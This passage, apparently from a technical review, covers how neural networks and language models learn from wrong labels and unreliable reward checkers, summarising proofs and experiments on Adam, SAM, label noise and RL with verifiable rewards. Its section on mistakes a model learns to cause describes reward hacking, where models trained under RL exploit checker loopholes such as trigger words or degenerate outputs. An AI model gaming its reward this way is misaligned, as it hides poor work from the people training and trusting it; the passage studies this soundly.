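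The case $L = 1$ is an exception to the main finding, and it shows that consistency alone does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the truth. The single false rule adds the same offset every time, each problem has one wrong answer, and the answers are of equal length, yet the correct answer holds 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. The rule may do worse because it needs the true product as an intermediate step, whereas $ab+c$ does not need $ab+ac$.

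### Errors that the model can predict

Another experiment varied how predictable the errors were. For each problem, the corpus contained one of about 17 possible wrong answers, and the conditions differed in how that answer was chosen. The table shows the results for a 474-million-parameter model on new problems, with answers of equal length.

| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
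|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned to use | 54.8% |
| Three digits in the problem | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The sum is as deterministic as the single digit, so the result depends on whether the model can learn the pattern. The difference between chance and one digit persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, with shares of 56.6% and 43.7%.

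The correct answer still has a 65.1% share when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selects, so its overall share of 43.4% does not show that the model prefers the false system. The overall share is low because the model also puts probability on the other wrong answers, which may only mean that it is less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov notes that the saved results cannot separate these explanations, and that the runs with random errors and those with learnable errors also used different problems.

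The frequency of the false rule has a much clearer effect. The pairwise test is fair when there is a single false rule, because there is only one wrong answer. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 53% of pairs when the two rules were equally common, in 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. As with flipped labels, the model favours the more common rule, although here it can keep both rules and divide its probability between them.

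In these corpora, nothing in a problem shows whether a correct or a false solution will follow. Ordinary text often contains such clues, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It learned to distinguish true from false statements internally, because doing so helps to predict what comes next. The context can then act like the logo on the photographs, and a model could learn to continue reliable text with truths and unreliable text with falsehoods.

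## Training methods that change the outcome

The proofs so far cover gradient descent and close variants, but practitioners often use other methods. Although the swap symmetry applies to these methods too, they can change which input features the network relies on and how much input noise it memorises. On some data, such changes are enough to reverse the learned direction.

### A faint copy with the opposite sign

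The clearest proof of such a reversal uses correctly labelled data. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size of each weight separately. Each input has two patches. One is the signal $y\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1 and lies along the first coordinate. The other contains Gaussian noise in $s$ randomly chosen coordinates and $-\alpha y\mu$, a fainter copy of the signal with the opposite sign. This is like having a small dog in the background of every cat photograph and a small cat in the background of every dog photograph. Both patches identify the class, but they require opposite weights on the first coordinate.

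The simulation used $d = 1{,}000$, $s = 100$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and 100 training examples per class. The network had two layers, and each neuron cubed its positive inner products. Training included weight decay, a small penalty on large weights.

Gradient descent learns the signal patch. All 100 examples of a class push a neuron towards the same $\mu$, while only one example pushes it towards each noise patch. The noise patches are about as long as $\mu$ here, so if a neuron responds equally to both, its response to the signal grows roughly 100 times as fast. Because of the cubing, larger responses grow faster, so the gap widens, and the network fits the training data before it has memorised much noise. In the theorem, the signal patch is also longer than the noise patch, and Zou and colleagues stress this as the reason gradient descent learns it.

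Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient keeps its sign, the result is close to $+1$ or $-1$, however small the gradient is. Zou and colleagues therefore analyse sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and then extend the proof to Adam. The reversal happens as follows:

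1. The signal occupies one coordinate, so a neuron's inner product with it changes by $\eta$ per step. A noise patch occupies 100 coordinates, and all 100 weights move at once. The inner product with that patch grows by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute noise values, or about $8\eta$. (This assumes that different examples have their noise in different coordinates, as in the theorem. In the simulation they overlap, which slows memorisation.)
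2. At first the signal patch determines the sign of the gradient on the first weight, which moves in the correct direction.
3. The faint copy pushes the same weight the other way. The slope of a cube is proportional to the square of the inner product, so the faint copy wins once $\alpha\,(w\cdot\xi)^2 > (w\cdot y\mu)^2$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the inner product with the noise patch has to be only about 2.2 times the one with the signal.
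4. The first weight then moves back by $\eta$ per step, passes zero and ends up pointing towards $-\mu$. Zou and colleagues title this lemma "Flip the feature learning".
5. Weight decay later limits the size of the weights but does not undo the pattern.

A new example of class $+1$ contains the full signal $\mu$ in one patch, which activates the $-1$ neurons but no longer activates the $+1$ neurons. The faint copy does activate the $+1$ neurons, but cubing reduces its effect to $0.2^3$, less than 1% of the full signal's, so the network usually predicts the wrong class. It still classifies the training examples correctly because it has memorised their noise.

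After 10,000 steps, both methods had a training error of zero. On 10,000 new examples, the test error was 0 for gradient descent and 0.884 for Adam. The theorem guarantees only that Adam's error is at least about one half, which is consistent with guessing. The simulated error is far higher, so the network trained with Adam has learned the negation of the signal.

Every label here is correct, and the reversed feature is really present in the inputs, whereas in the two-patch model only mislabelled examples favour $-\mu$. If the signal lies along one coordinate that the input noise doesn't affect, the sign of each step along it depends on the same sum over clean and mislabelled examples in both sign descent and gradient descent. The result therefore gives no reason to expect Adam to reverse a signal just because a minority of labels are wrong. It does show that correct labels and zero training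 error don't determine which direction is learned, even for two methods that start from the same weights.

The reversal also requires a network with many different solutions. With any weight decay, a convex objective such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier has a single best solution, and Zou and colleagues proved that both methods reach practically the same one. Sign descent can also generalise poorly outside convolutional networks. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, proved that in a small transformer it fits noisy data quickly but generalises poorly, and showed that Adam behaves similarly.

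### Small batches restore the signal

Zou and colleagues computed each Adam step from the whole training set, but in practice each step uses a small batch. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* that this changes the result. On the same kind of data, Adam reaches a test error near zero with small batches, but still does no better than guessing when each batch contains a fixed fraction of the training set.

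In full-batch sign descent, one pass through the data changes a neuron's inner product with the signal by $\eta$ and with each noise patch by about $8\eta$. With 50 batches per pass, the inner product with the signal can grow by $50\eta$, because the signal appears in every batch. Each noise patch appears in only one batch, so the neuron's inner product with it still grows by about $8\eta$.

Adam also erases some of the memorised noise between an example's appearances. While the example is absent, only weight decay contributes a gradient to its noise weights, and Adam scales this tiny gradient up to a full step towards zero. This requires only enough batches per pass for the example's gradient to fade from Adam's running averages before the example appears again.

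The same scaling makes Adam sensitive to the strength of the weight decay. If the penalty's gradient is larger than the loss's, the penalty determines every step, and the network never leaves its small starting weights. AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay outside the scaling, tolerates a much larger penalty. The theorem for AdamW requires more batches per pass because AdamW erases the noise more slowly.

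Tang and colleagues tested these predictions by training two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. Test error rose sharply for both Adam and AdamW once the batch size passed a critical value. At a batch size of 16, Adam's error jumped when weight decay exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5. The experiments did not add a reversed feature to the photographs, so the higher error is not evidence of a reversal. Tang and colleagues also note that some modern vision networks train well with large batches, which their theory doesn't explain.

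### Fresh flips at every step

Deliberately wrong labels can help a network learn a weak signal if they keep changing. In label-noise gradient descent, the training set has correct labels, but at every step the algorithm flips each label with probability $p$ for that step only. If a wrong label were fixed, it would push in the same direction throughout training, and the network could eventually fit it by memorising the example's noise. Temporary flips prevent this because the network has no consistent wrong label to fit.

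Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR* *Regime?*, analysed this method in the two-patch model with neurons that square their positive inner products. The dimension $d$ exceeds $n^2$, and $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small. Their theorems contrast the two methods:

| | Training loss | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient descent | falls towards zero | at least 0.24 |
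| Label-noise gradient descent | stays at a constant level | at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$ |

Here $C$ is a positive constant. The flip probability must be below a small constant but high enough that the number of flips stays close to its average.

Memorisation stops growing for the same reason as in the case without input noise. Once an example's margin for its correct label reaches $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, the updates from its correct and flipped labels cancel on average, and training tends to reduce a higher margin.

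This alone doesn't explain why the signal keeps growing, since an example whose average push is zero doesn't push the signal on average either. The randomness of the steps probably explains it. With squared responses, each step changes a neuron's inner products by a percentage. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves a loss of 1%, because $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. The inner product with a noise patch swings like this because only one example affects it. The inner product with the signal depends on all the examples of a class, whose flips mostly average out within a step. Memorisation therefore stays level only if the average push is slightly above zero, and that push also makes the signal grow.

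In this account the growth rate is proportional to $\eta^2$, so the benefit vanishes for very small steps. With infinitely small steps, the logarithm of the signal's inner product would grow only about $\tfrac12 n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times as much as that of the average memorised inner product, and the signal would stop growing once memorisation stopped. The theorem of Huang and colleagues allows arbitrarily small learning rates and gives a signal growth rate proportional to $\eta$, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The theorem may need a lower limit on the learning rate. Their main simulation used a learning rate of 0.5, far above the theorem's upper limit of about 0.002, ignoring logarithms.

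A related result also depends on the square of the learning rate $\eta$. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, studies two-layer linear networks that predict numbers, with fresh random errors added to the targets. The errors make the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights until the network can align with the true solution. The time the neurons take to move well away from their starting weights is inversely proportional to $\eta^2$ and to the variance of the added errors. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fresh label flips at rates of 5% to 20% raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

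Huang and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions and $p = 0.1$. Standard gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but predicted poorly. With fresh flips, the loss oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Fresh flips also helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%.

They then trained a VGG-16 network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 per class. To vary the signal-to-noise ratio, they added Gaussian noise to each image's high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. Both methods used the whole training set at each of 5,000 steps, and the label-noise version flipped 20% of the labels at each step. The label-noise version was more accurate on test images at every level of image noise, and its advantage grew as that noise got stronger.

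Fresh label noise can also help Adam. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses how Adam drifts among solutions that already fit the data. Under this kind of noise, Adam can settle only at stationary points of the sum of the square roots of the loss's curvature along each weight. Reducing this sum favours solutions in which few weights matter, which helps if the true rule is sparse.

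### Sharpness-aware minimisation and the signal threshold

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also holds back memorisation, and here the theory covers fixed wrong labels. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance $\tau$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient at that point, and applies it to the original weights. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

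In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared SAM with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a batch of examples at each step. They extended the two-patch model to more noise patches and flipped labels at a small fixed rate $p$. A batch can contain mostly wrong labels by chance, but they proved that this happens too rarely to matter, and SGD has the same threshold as plain gradient descent.

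Training with SAM first and SGD afterwards removes most of the dependence on dimension. The noisy test error then comes as close to $p$ as desired for any signal longer than about $\sigma$, up to logarithms and the number of patches. With 100 examples and $\sigma = 1$, and leaving out constants, the required signal lengths are:

| Dimension $d$ | SGD | SAM, then SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 1 |
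| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |

SAM limits noise memorisation by switching neurons off. When a neuron of the observed class responds to the noise patch of an example in the batch, SAM's uphill step on the loss lowers that example's margin by reducing the response. With a suitable $\tau$, the neuron's inner product with the patch falls below zero and its ReLU becomes inactive, so the gradient at the shifted weights no longer pushes the neuron towards the patch. The neuron therefore memorises very little noise, whether the label is right or wrong.

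The uphill move can't similarly stop the neuron from learning the signal. A neuron that no longer responds to $\mu$ responds to $-\mu$ instead, and clean examples of either class raise $\gamma$. After the switch to SGD, training fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, but by then the signal is strong enough to determine predictions on new inputs.

Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 examples and up to 20,000 dimensions, in which SAM predicted well over a wider range of signal lengths than gradient descent. The simulation had no wrong labels, so it supports the claim about memorisation but doesn't test the claim about flips.

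SAM's protection depends on lowering the loss of every example. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) studied networks that must forget part of their training data. One method raises the loss on the examples to forget while lowering it on the rest. For the examples to forget, SAM's first move increases the neuron's response to the noise patch instead of reducing it, so the neuron stays active. They proved that SAM overfits to these examples about as much as SGD does, but still suppresses memorisation of the others.

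### Why SAM tolerates wrong labels in deep networks

On photographs, SAM's advantage is largest when many labels are wrong. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) looked for the reason using a version of SAM that makes a separate uphill move for each example. They examined the two factors of each example's gradient, the loss weight and the Jacobian, which describes how the network's output changes with its weights.

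In a linear model the Jacobian is the input, so SAM can change only the loss weight. The uphill move lowers each margin $z$ by a constant $c$, which is $\tau$ times the length of the input, and the loss weight becomes $1/(1+e^{z-c})$. With $c = 2$, the loss weight of a clean example at a margin of 3 rises from 0.05 to 0.27, while that of a mislabelled example at $-3$ rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The ratio of the mislabelled example's weight to the clean example's falls from 20 to 3.7. With 10% of the labels wrong, the signal grows only if this ratio is below 9, so the signal would shrink without SAM and grow with it. As $\tau$ increases, all the loss weights approach 1, and every step adds the plain average of $\tilde y_i x_i$, which is the direction of the first gradient step.

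Deep networks show the same change in loss weights, but it explains little of the benefit. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and applied SAM's uphill move to one factor at a time:

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the loss weight only | 54.1% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |
| SAM on the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
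| Full SAM | 69.5% |

In a two-layer linear network, the Jacobian part of SAM acts roughly like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the activations that feed into it. This penalty keeps the network's outputs small, so clean examples still have some loss, and still influence training, after the network has learned to classify them correctly. Adding such a penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage.

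The neuron switching that Chen and colleagues described also changes the Jacobian, so the two explanations are compatible. But the linear network has no neurons to switch off, and the experiment doesn't show how much switching contributes in a ResNet. The accuracies in the table are the highest each method reached during training. Test accuracy peaked partway through and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, so training with SAM still needs to stop early.

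## Experiments with corrupted labels and corrupted rewards

Most of the proofs apply only when nearly all labels are correct or the inputs are far simpler than photographs and text. Experiments can also cover datasets in which every label is wrong and automatic checkers that reward wrong answers more often than right ones. Their results mostly agree with the majority rule on both sides of the boundary. The main exceptions come from reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own answers and can change how often its checker makes mistakes.

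### Random labels added to clean ones

In an early experiment, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*) kept each correctly labelled image and added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of it. On MNIST, with 100 random labels per clean label, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of test images correctly.

A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels added to the clean one, the true digit receives about 11 of an image's 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10. The true digit leads by only one percentage point, and around 89% of the labels are wrong, just under the 90% threshold for ten classes. Adding uniformly random labels can never push the share of wrong labels past that threshold, because the added labels favor no class and the clean one keeps the true class ahead.

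The network had to combine information from many images to find the true signal. On a single image, the number of times a given digit appears as a label typically varies by about 3, so the most common label is usually wrong.

A 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with ten random labels for every clean one. On MNIST, at the highest ratio of random to clean labels, the convolutional network reached 91%, while a perceptron without hidden layers reached only 40%.

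Rolnick and colleagues also measured how many clean images the network needs when there are $\alpha$ random labels for every clean one. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean images at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. In the first training step, only one label in $1+\alpha$ is informative, so $N$ labels in total are equivalent to $N/(1+\alpha)^2$ clean labels, or $n/(1+\alpha)$ if $n$ of the $N$ are clean. The number of clean images needed should therefore grow in proportion to $1+\alpha$. Going from $\alpha = 10$ to $\alpha = 50$ raises it by a factor of $51/11 \approx 4.6$, close to the measured factor of 5.

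Another experiment used 20 noisy labels per clean one and assigned more of the errors to one wrong class than to the others. Accuracy stayed about the same as with evenly spread errors until that class's label was almost as common as the true one. Visual similarity between the two classes made little difference.

The damage also depends on which images have the wrong labels. When Rolnick and colleagues put random CIFAR-10 labels on images from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When they put the labels on images of pure static, accuracy didn't fall at all. In terms of the two-patch model, static contains no $\mu$, so a random label on it doesn't change the signal coefficient.

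Larger batches also helped. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from the true labels, which are slightly more common, add up. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels in the loss with their average effect, accuracy stayed the same however large $\alpha$ was.

### MNIST with up to 100% wrong labels

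*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* also covers the other side of the threshold. Baygorrea and Gomes replaced a fixed share of the MNIST training labels with wrong digits, chosen evenly among the nine possibilities. At each error rate, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons ten times, with 200 passes through the data each time.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled examples given their true class after 5 passes | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised at the end |
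|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |
| 100% | – | – | 0.5% | 96.2% |

With up to 80% of the labels wrong, the network first learns the true digits, as expected below the 90% threshold. Its test accuracy peaks after three to six passes through the training data, and it then memorises nearly all the wrong labels.

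The final accuracy is close to the share of correct labels in the training set, especially at higher error rates. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training image would behave similarly. This differs greatly from the benign overfitting of the two-patch model, where inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. MNIST, by contrast, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so a new digit often has close neighbours with wrong labels.

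Even the 20.0% in the fifth row is twice the 10% expected from guessing. The network still predicts the true digit more often than the average wrong one, so this is not a reversal.

The choice of optimiser made little difference. The main runs used Adam, which never quite fitted all the wrong labels. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum did fit them, and its accuracy fell by 39.8 points on average between the best pass and the last, compared with 40.3 for Adam. (Both averages cover error rates from 20% to 80%.)

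The experiment also tested two practical suggestions from the theory. One was to stop training when accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaks. With 1,000 held-out examples, this rule gave accuracy within 0.4 points of that at the best possible stopping time for error rates up to 60%, and within 2.0 points at 80%.

Another method was to look for wrong labels among the examples with high loss. At an error rate of 80%, a random mislabelled example had a higher loss than a random clean one 97.7% of the time when losses were averaged over the first ten passes. Averaged over 50 passes, the figure fell to 72.2%, because by then the network had memorised many of the wrong labels.

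### Labels that are all wrong, random or shifted

When every label was wrong, test accuracy was below chance from the first pass and ended at 0.5%. This is the ten-class version of learning the flipped signal, because the network learns to predict a digit other than the one shown. Baygorrea and Gomes had predicted this in writing before the main runs. Final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, was 1.6%.

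A reversed network is much less informative with ten classes than with two, where its outputs only need to be swapped. In this experiment, the predictions contained only about 4% of the information needed to identify the digit. A network that always avoided the true digit and otherwise guessed would provide 4.6%. The training data contain much more information, since a learner who knew every label was wrong could look for the digit never used to label similar images. Ishida and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks can learn from labels of this kind.

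Labels drawn at random from all ten digits are wrong 90% of the time, which is exactly the threshold. Training on them gave a test accuracy of 10.1%, and the predictions contained almost no information about the true digit. Shuffling the original labels among the images also gave 10.1%. The network therefore learned less about the digits from labels that were 90% wrong than from labels that were 100% wrong.

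Baygorrea and Gomes also tried pair flips, which always change a digit's label to the next digit. This lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. After one pass with 40% of the labels flipped, the network already gave 21.0% of the mislabelled examples their wrong label, compared with 0.8% when the same share of errors was spread evenly.

Little of this early agreement was memorisation. The network predicted the next digit for part of each class, whether or not the image was mislabelled, and that alone would produce 19.4% agreement. Its predictions were briefly split between two common labels, as one would expect when the two are almost equally common. The highest flip rate was 40%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the shifted label is more common than the true one.

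### Labels from people

Human labelling errors lower a network's accuracy more than artificial errors at the same rate. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. Zhu and colleagues used this dataset to estimate relative signal strength. For comparison, Wei and colleagues made artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but with errors that did not depend on the individual image. The table shows test accuracy for a 34-layer network with ordinary training.

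| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three workers | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

(The last set uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, so it overstates the error rate of a typical worker, which was about 18%.)

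The workers' mistakes depended on the picture. They often confused trucks with cars, and within a class, some groups of similar images had much higher error rates than others. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise such errors more easily than artificial ones. If the trucks that people call cars look like cars, the wrong labels form a pattern that the network can learn.

Even in the worst set, the correct label is the most likely label for nearly all images, according to the estimate by Zhu and colleagues described earlier.

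The results are less favourable for CIFAR-100N, which has 100 categories. One worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels are wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one particular wrong label is more common than the correct one, so the majority rule predicts that a network will learn the wrong name for many of these images. Overall accuracy fell from 76.7% to 55.5%. Some of the labels counted as wrong are not really mistakes. Several pictures show a man holding a flatfish, and the official label is "flatfish", but the workers answered "man".

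### Signal strength stays fixed in these experiments

These image experiments all varied the rate or pattern of the errors. Rolnick and colleagues also varied the number of clean labels, which changes the sample size but not the signal. No experiment made the digits fainter or the photographs noisier while keeping the labels the same. Fashion-MNIST is harder than MNIST, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for switching between them to count as a controlled change in signal strength.

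Of the image-classifier experiments covered so far, only the VGG-16 runs by Huang and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio directly, and those runs had no permanently wrong labels. Han and colleagues trained a VGG network on images of airplanes and cars with wrong labels, but only at a flip rate of 20%. The experiments on real images therefore give good evidence that the rate and pattern of label errors decide whether a network learns the true signal or its negation, but the claim that signal strength decides how useful the learned signal is rests mainly on theory and simulations with artificial data.

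### How a faulty checker changes the answers

A language model can also learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The checker might compare the answer with an answer key or run a program through a set of tests. A checker that makes mistakes is like a careless labeller, and Youden's index $J$ measures how informative its rewards are.

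Rad and colleagues derived how $v$ changes, where $v$ is the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. Let $\tau_+$ be the rate at which the checker rejects right answers, and $\tau_-$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

1. A right answer earns an average reward of $1-\tau_+$, and a wrong one earns $\tau_-$. The difference is $J = 1-\tau_+-\tau_-$.
2. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of the group of answers and divides by the standard deviation $s$. In a large group, right answers therefore score $J/s$ higher than wrong ones on average.
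3. Write $v = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that a larger $z$ means more wrong answers. Training changes $z$ in proportion to each answer's score times the slope of its log-probability, which is $1-v$ for a wrong answer and $-v$ for a right one. Averaged over the answers, with mean scores $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and $A_{\text{right}}$, this is
$$v(1-v)A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-v)v\,A_{\text{right}} = -v(1-v)\frac{J}{s}.$$
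4. A small change in $z$ changes $v$ by $v(1-v)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, this gives
$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,v^2(1-v)^2 .$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is positive, become more common if it is negative, and stay equally common if it is zero. The size of $J$ affects only how fast this change happens, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". A model that never produces a right answer has $v = 1$ and cannot improve, however good the checker is.

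In practice, training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. According to Rad and colleagues, $v$ then settles between its starting value and 0 if $J$ is positive, or between its starting value and 1 if $J$ is negative. With the penalty, the size of $J$ also affects the final accuracy, so the slogan no longer holds exactly.

### Coding problems with a deliberately unreliable checker

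Rad and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran tests on each program the model wrote, then randomly changed some of the results before using them as rewards. Training took 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. This share was about 12.8% before training.

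| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction is as predicted in every row. The third row also shows that a model can still improve when one of the two error rates exceeds 50%, provided that they add up to less than 100%. The checker there rejected 70% of the right programs but accepted no wrong ones.

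After 1,410 steps, accuracy still differed by about 6 points between the best and worst positive values of $J$. The experiment doesn't test whether all positive values eventually lead to the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this to the equation's late behaviour, but that behaviour implies the opposite. If the checker never rejects a right answer, $v$ eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$, and otherwise only like $1/t$, so the checker in the fourth row should eventually do better.

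The start of training offers a better explanation. At 12.8% correct, the checker in the third row accepts only about 4% of the answers and the one in the fourth row about 74%. The rewards vary less in the third row, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the difference between right and wrong answers more. The equation makes initial learning about 2.3 times as fast there. In groups of eight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.25, because many groups contain no accepted answer and teach the model nothing. (Both figures treat all problems as equally hard.)

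The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much faster than the equation predicts. The initial change should be less than a tenth as fast as with a perfect checker, yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time it took to gain 8.0 with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the model's answers become longer as it gets worse and exceed the length limit. The training software gives truncated answers no reward, so more right answers would be rejected, lowering $J$ further.

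This experiment also varies only the checker's errors. Rad and colleagues used the same model and problems throughout, so they did not vary the closest equivalent to signal strength, which is how often the model can solve a problem.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning, as the equation predicts. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50% flips, where $J$ is zero, the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although $J$ was 0.4, so the sign of $J$ doesn't reliably predict the result for every model.

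### Mistakes that a model learns to cause

The derivation assumes that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose instead that its only error is to accept wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and that 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. Then $J$ starts at 0.99. But answers with the phrase always earn the reward, so training makes them more common. Once every answer contains the phrase, the checker accepts everything, so $J$ is zero and correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones.

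In supervised learning, the network can't change the labels in its training set, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the answers that the checker judges, so $J$ can change during training even if the checker stays the same.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems. With a reliable checker, the model solved 85.6% of the problems at the first attempt. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the share fell to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because it brought too little reward for the model to learn it.

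Models also learn to exploit such loopholes in ordinary checkers. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the two words "Thought Process:".

Other systematic errors did less harm because the model couldn't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhang in which incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. The training reward rose by about 8 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

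Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. The average accuracy loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references to 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Even replacing all of them didn't completely reverse what the model learned, perhaps partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

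### Improvement from random rewards

Improvements at $J = 0$ are the hardest results to reconcile with the rule. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with similar training, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

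Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have another source. Gupta and Joshi compare three explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that it strengthens habits the model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in the form of computer code happens to work well on these problems.
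- Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards led to stable gains.
- Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping is too weak to have this effect. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model and report them for models outside the Qwen family too.

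The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. But in all three accounts, random rewards bring out an ability the model already had. This fits the coding experiment, where training with a $J = 0$ checker improved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.6 points.

A rise in test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a checker is informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a second copy of the model on random rewards and testing both copies on problems published after the model's training data were collected.
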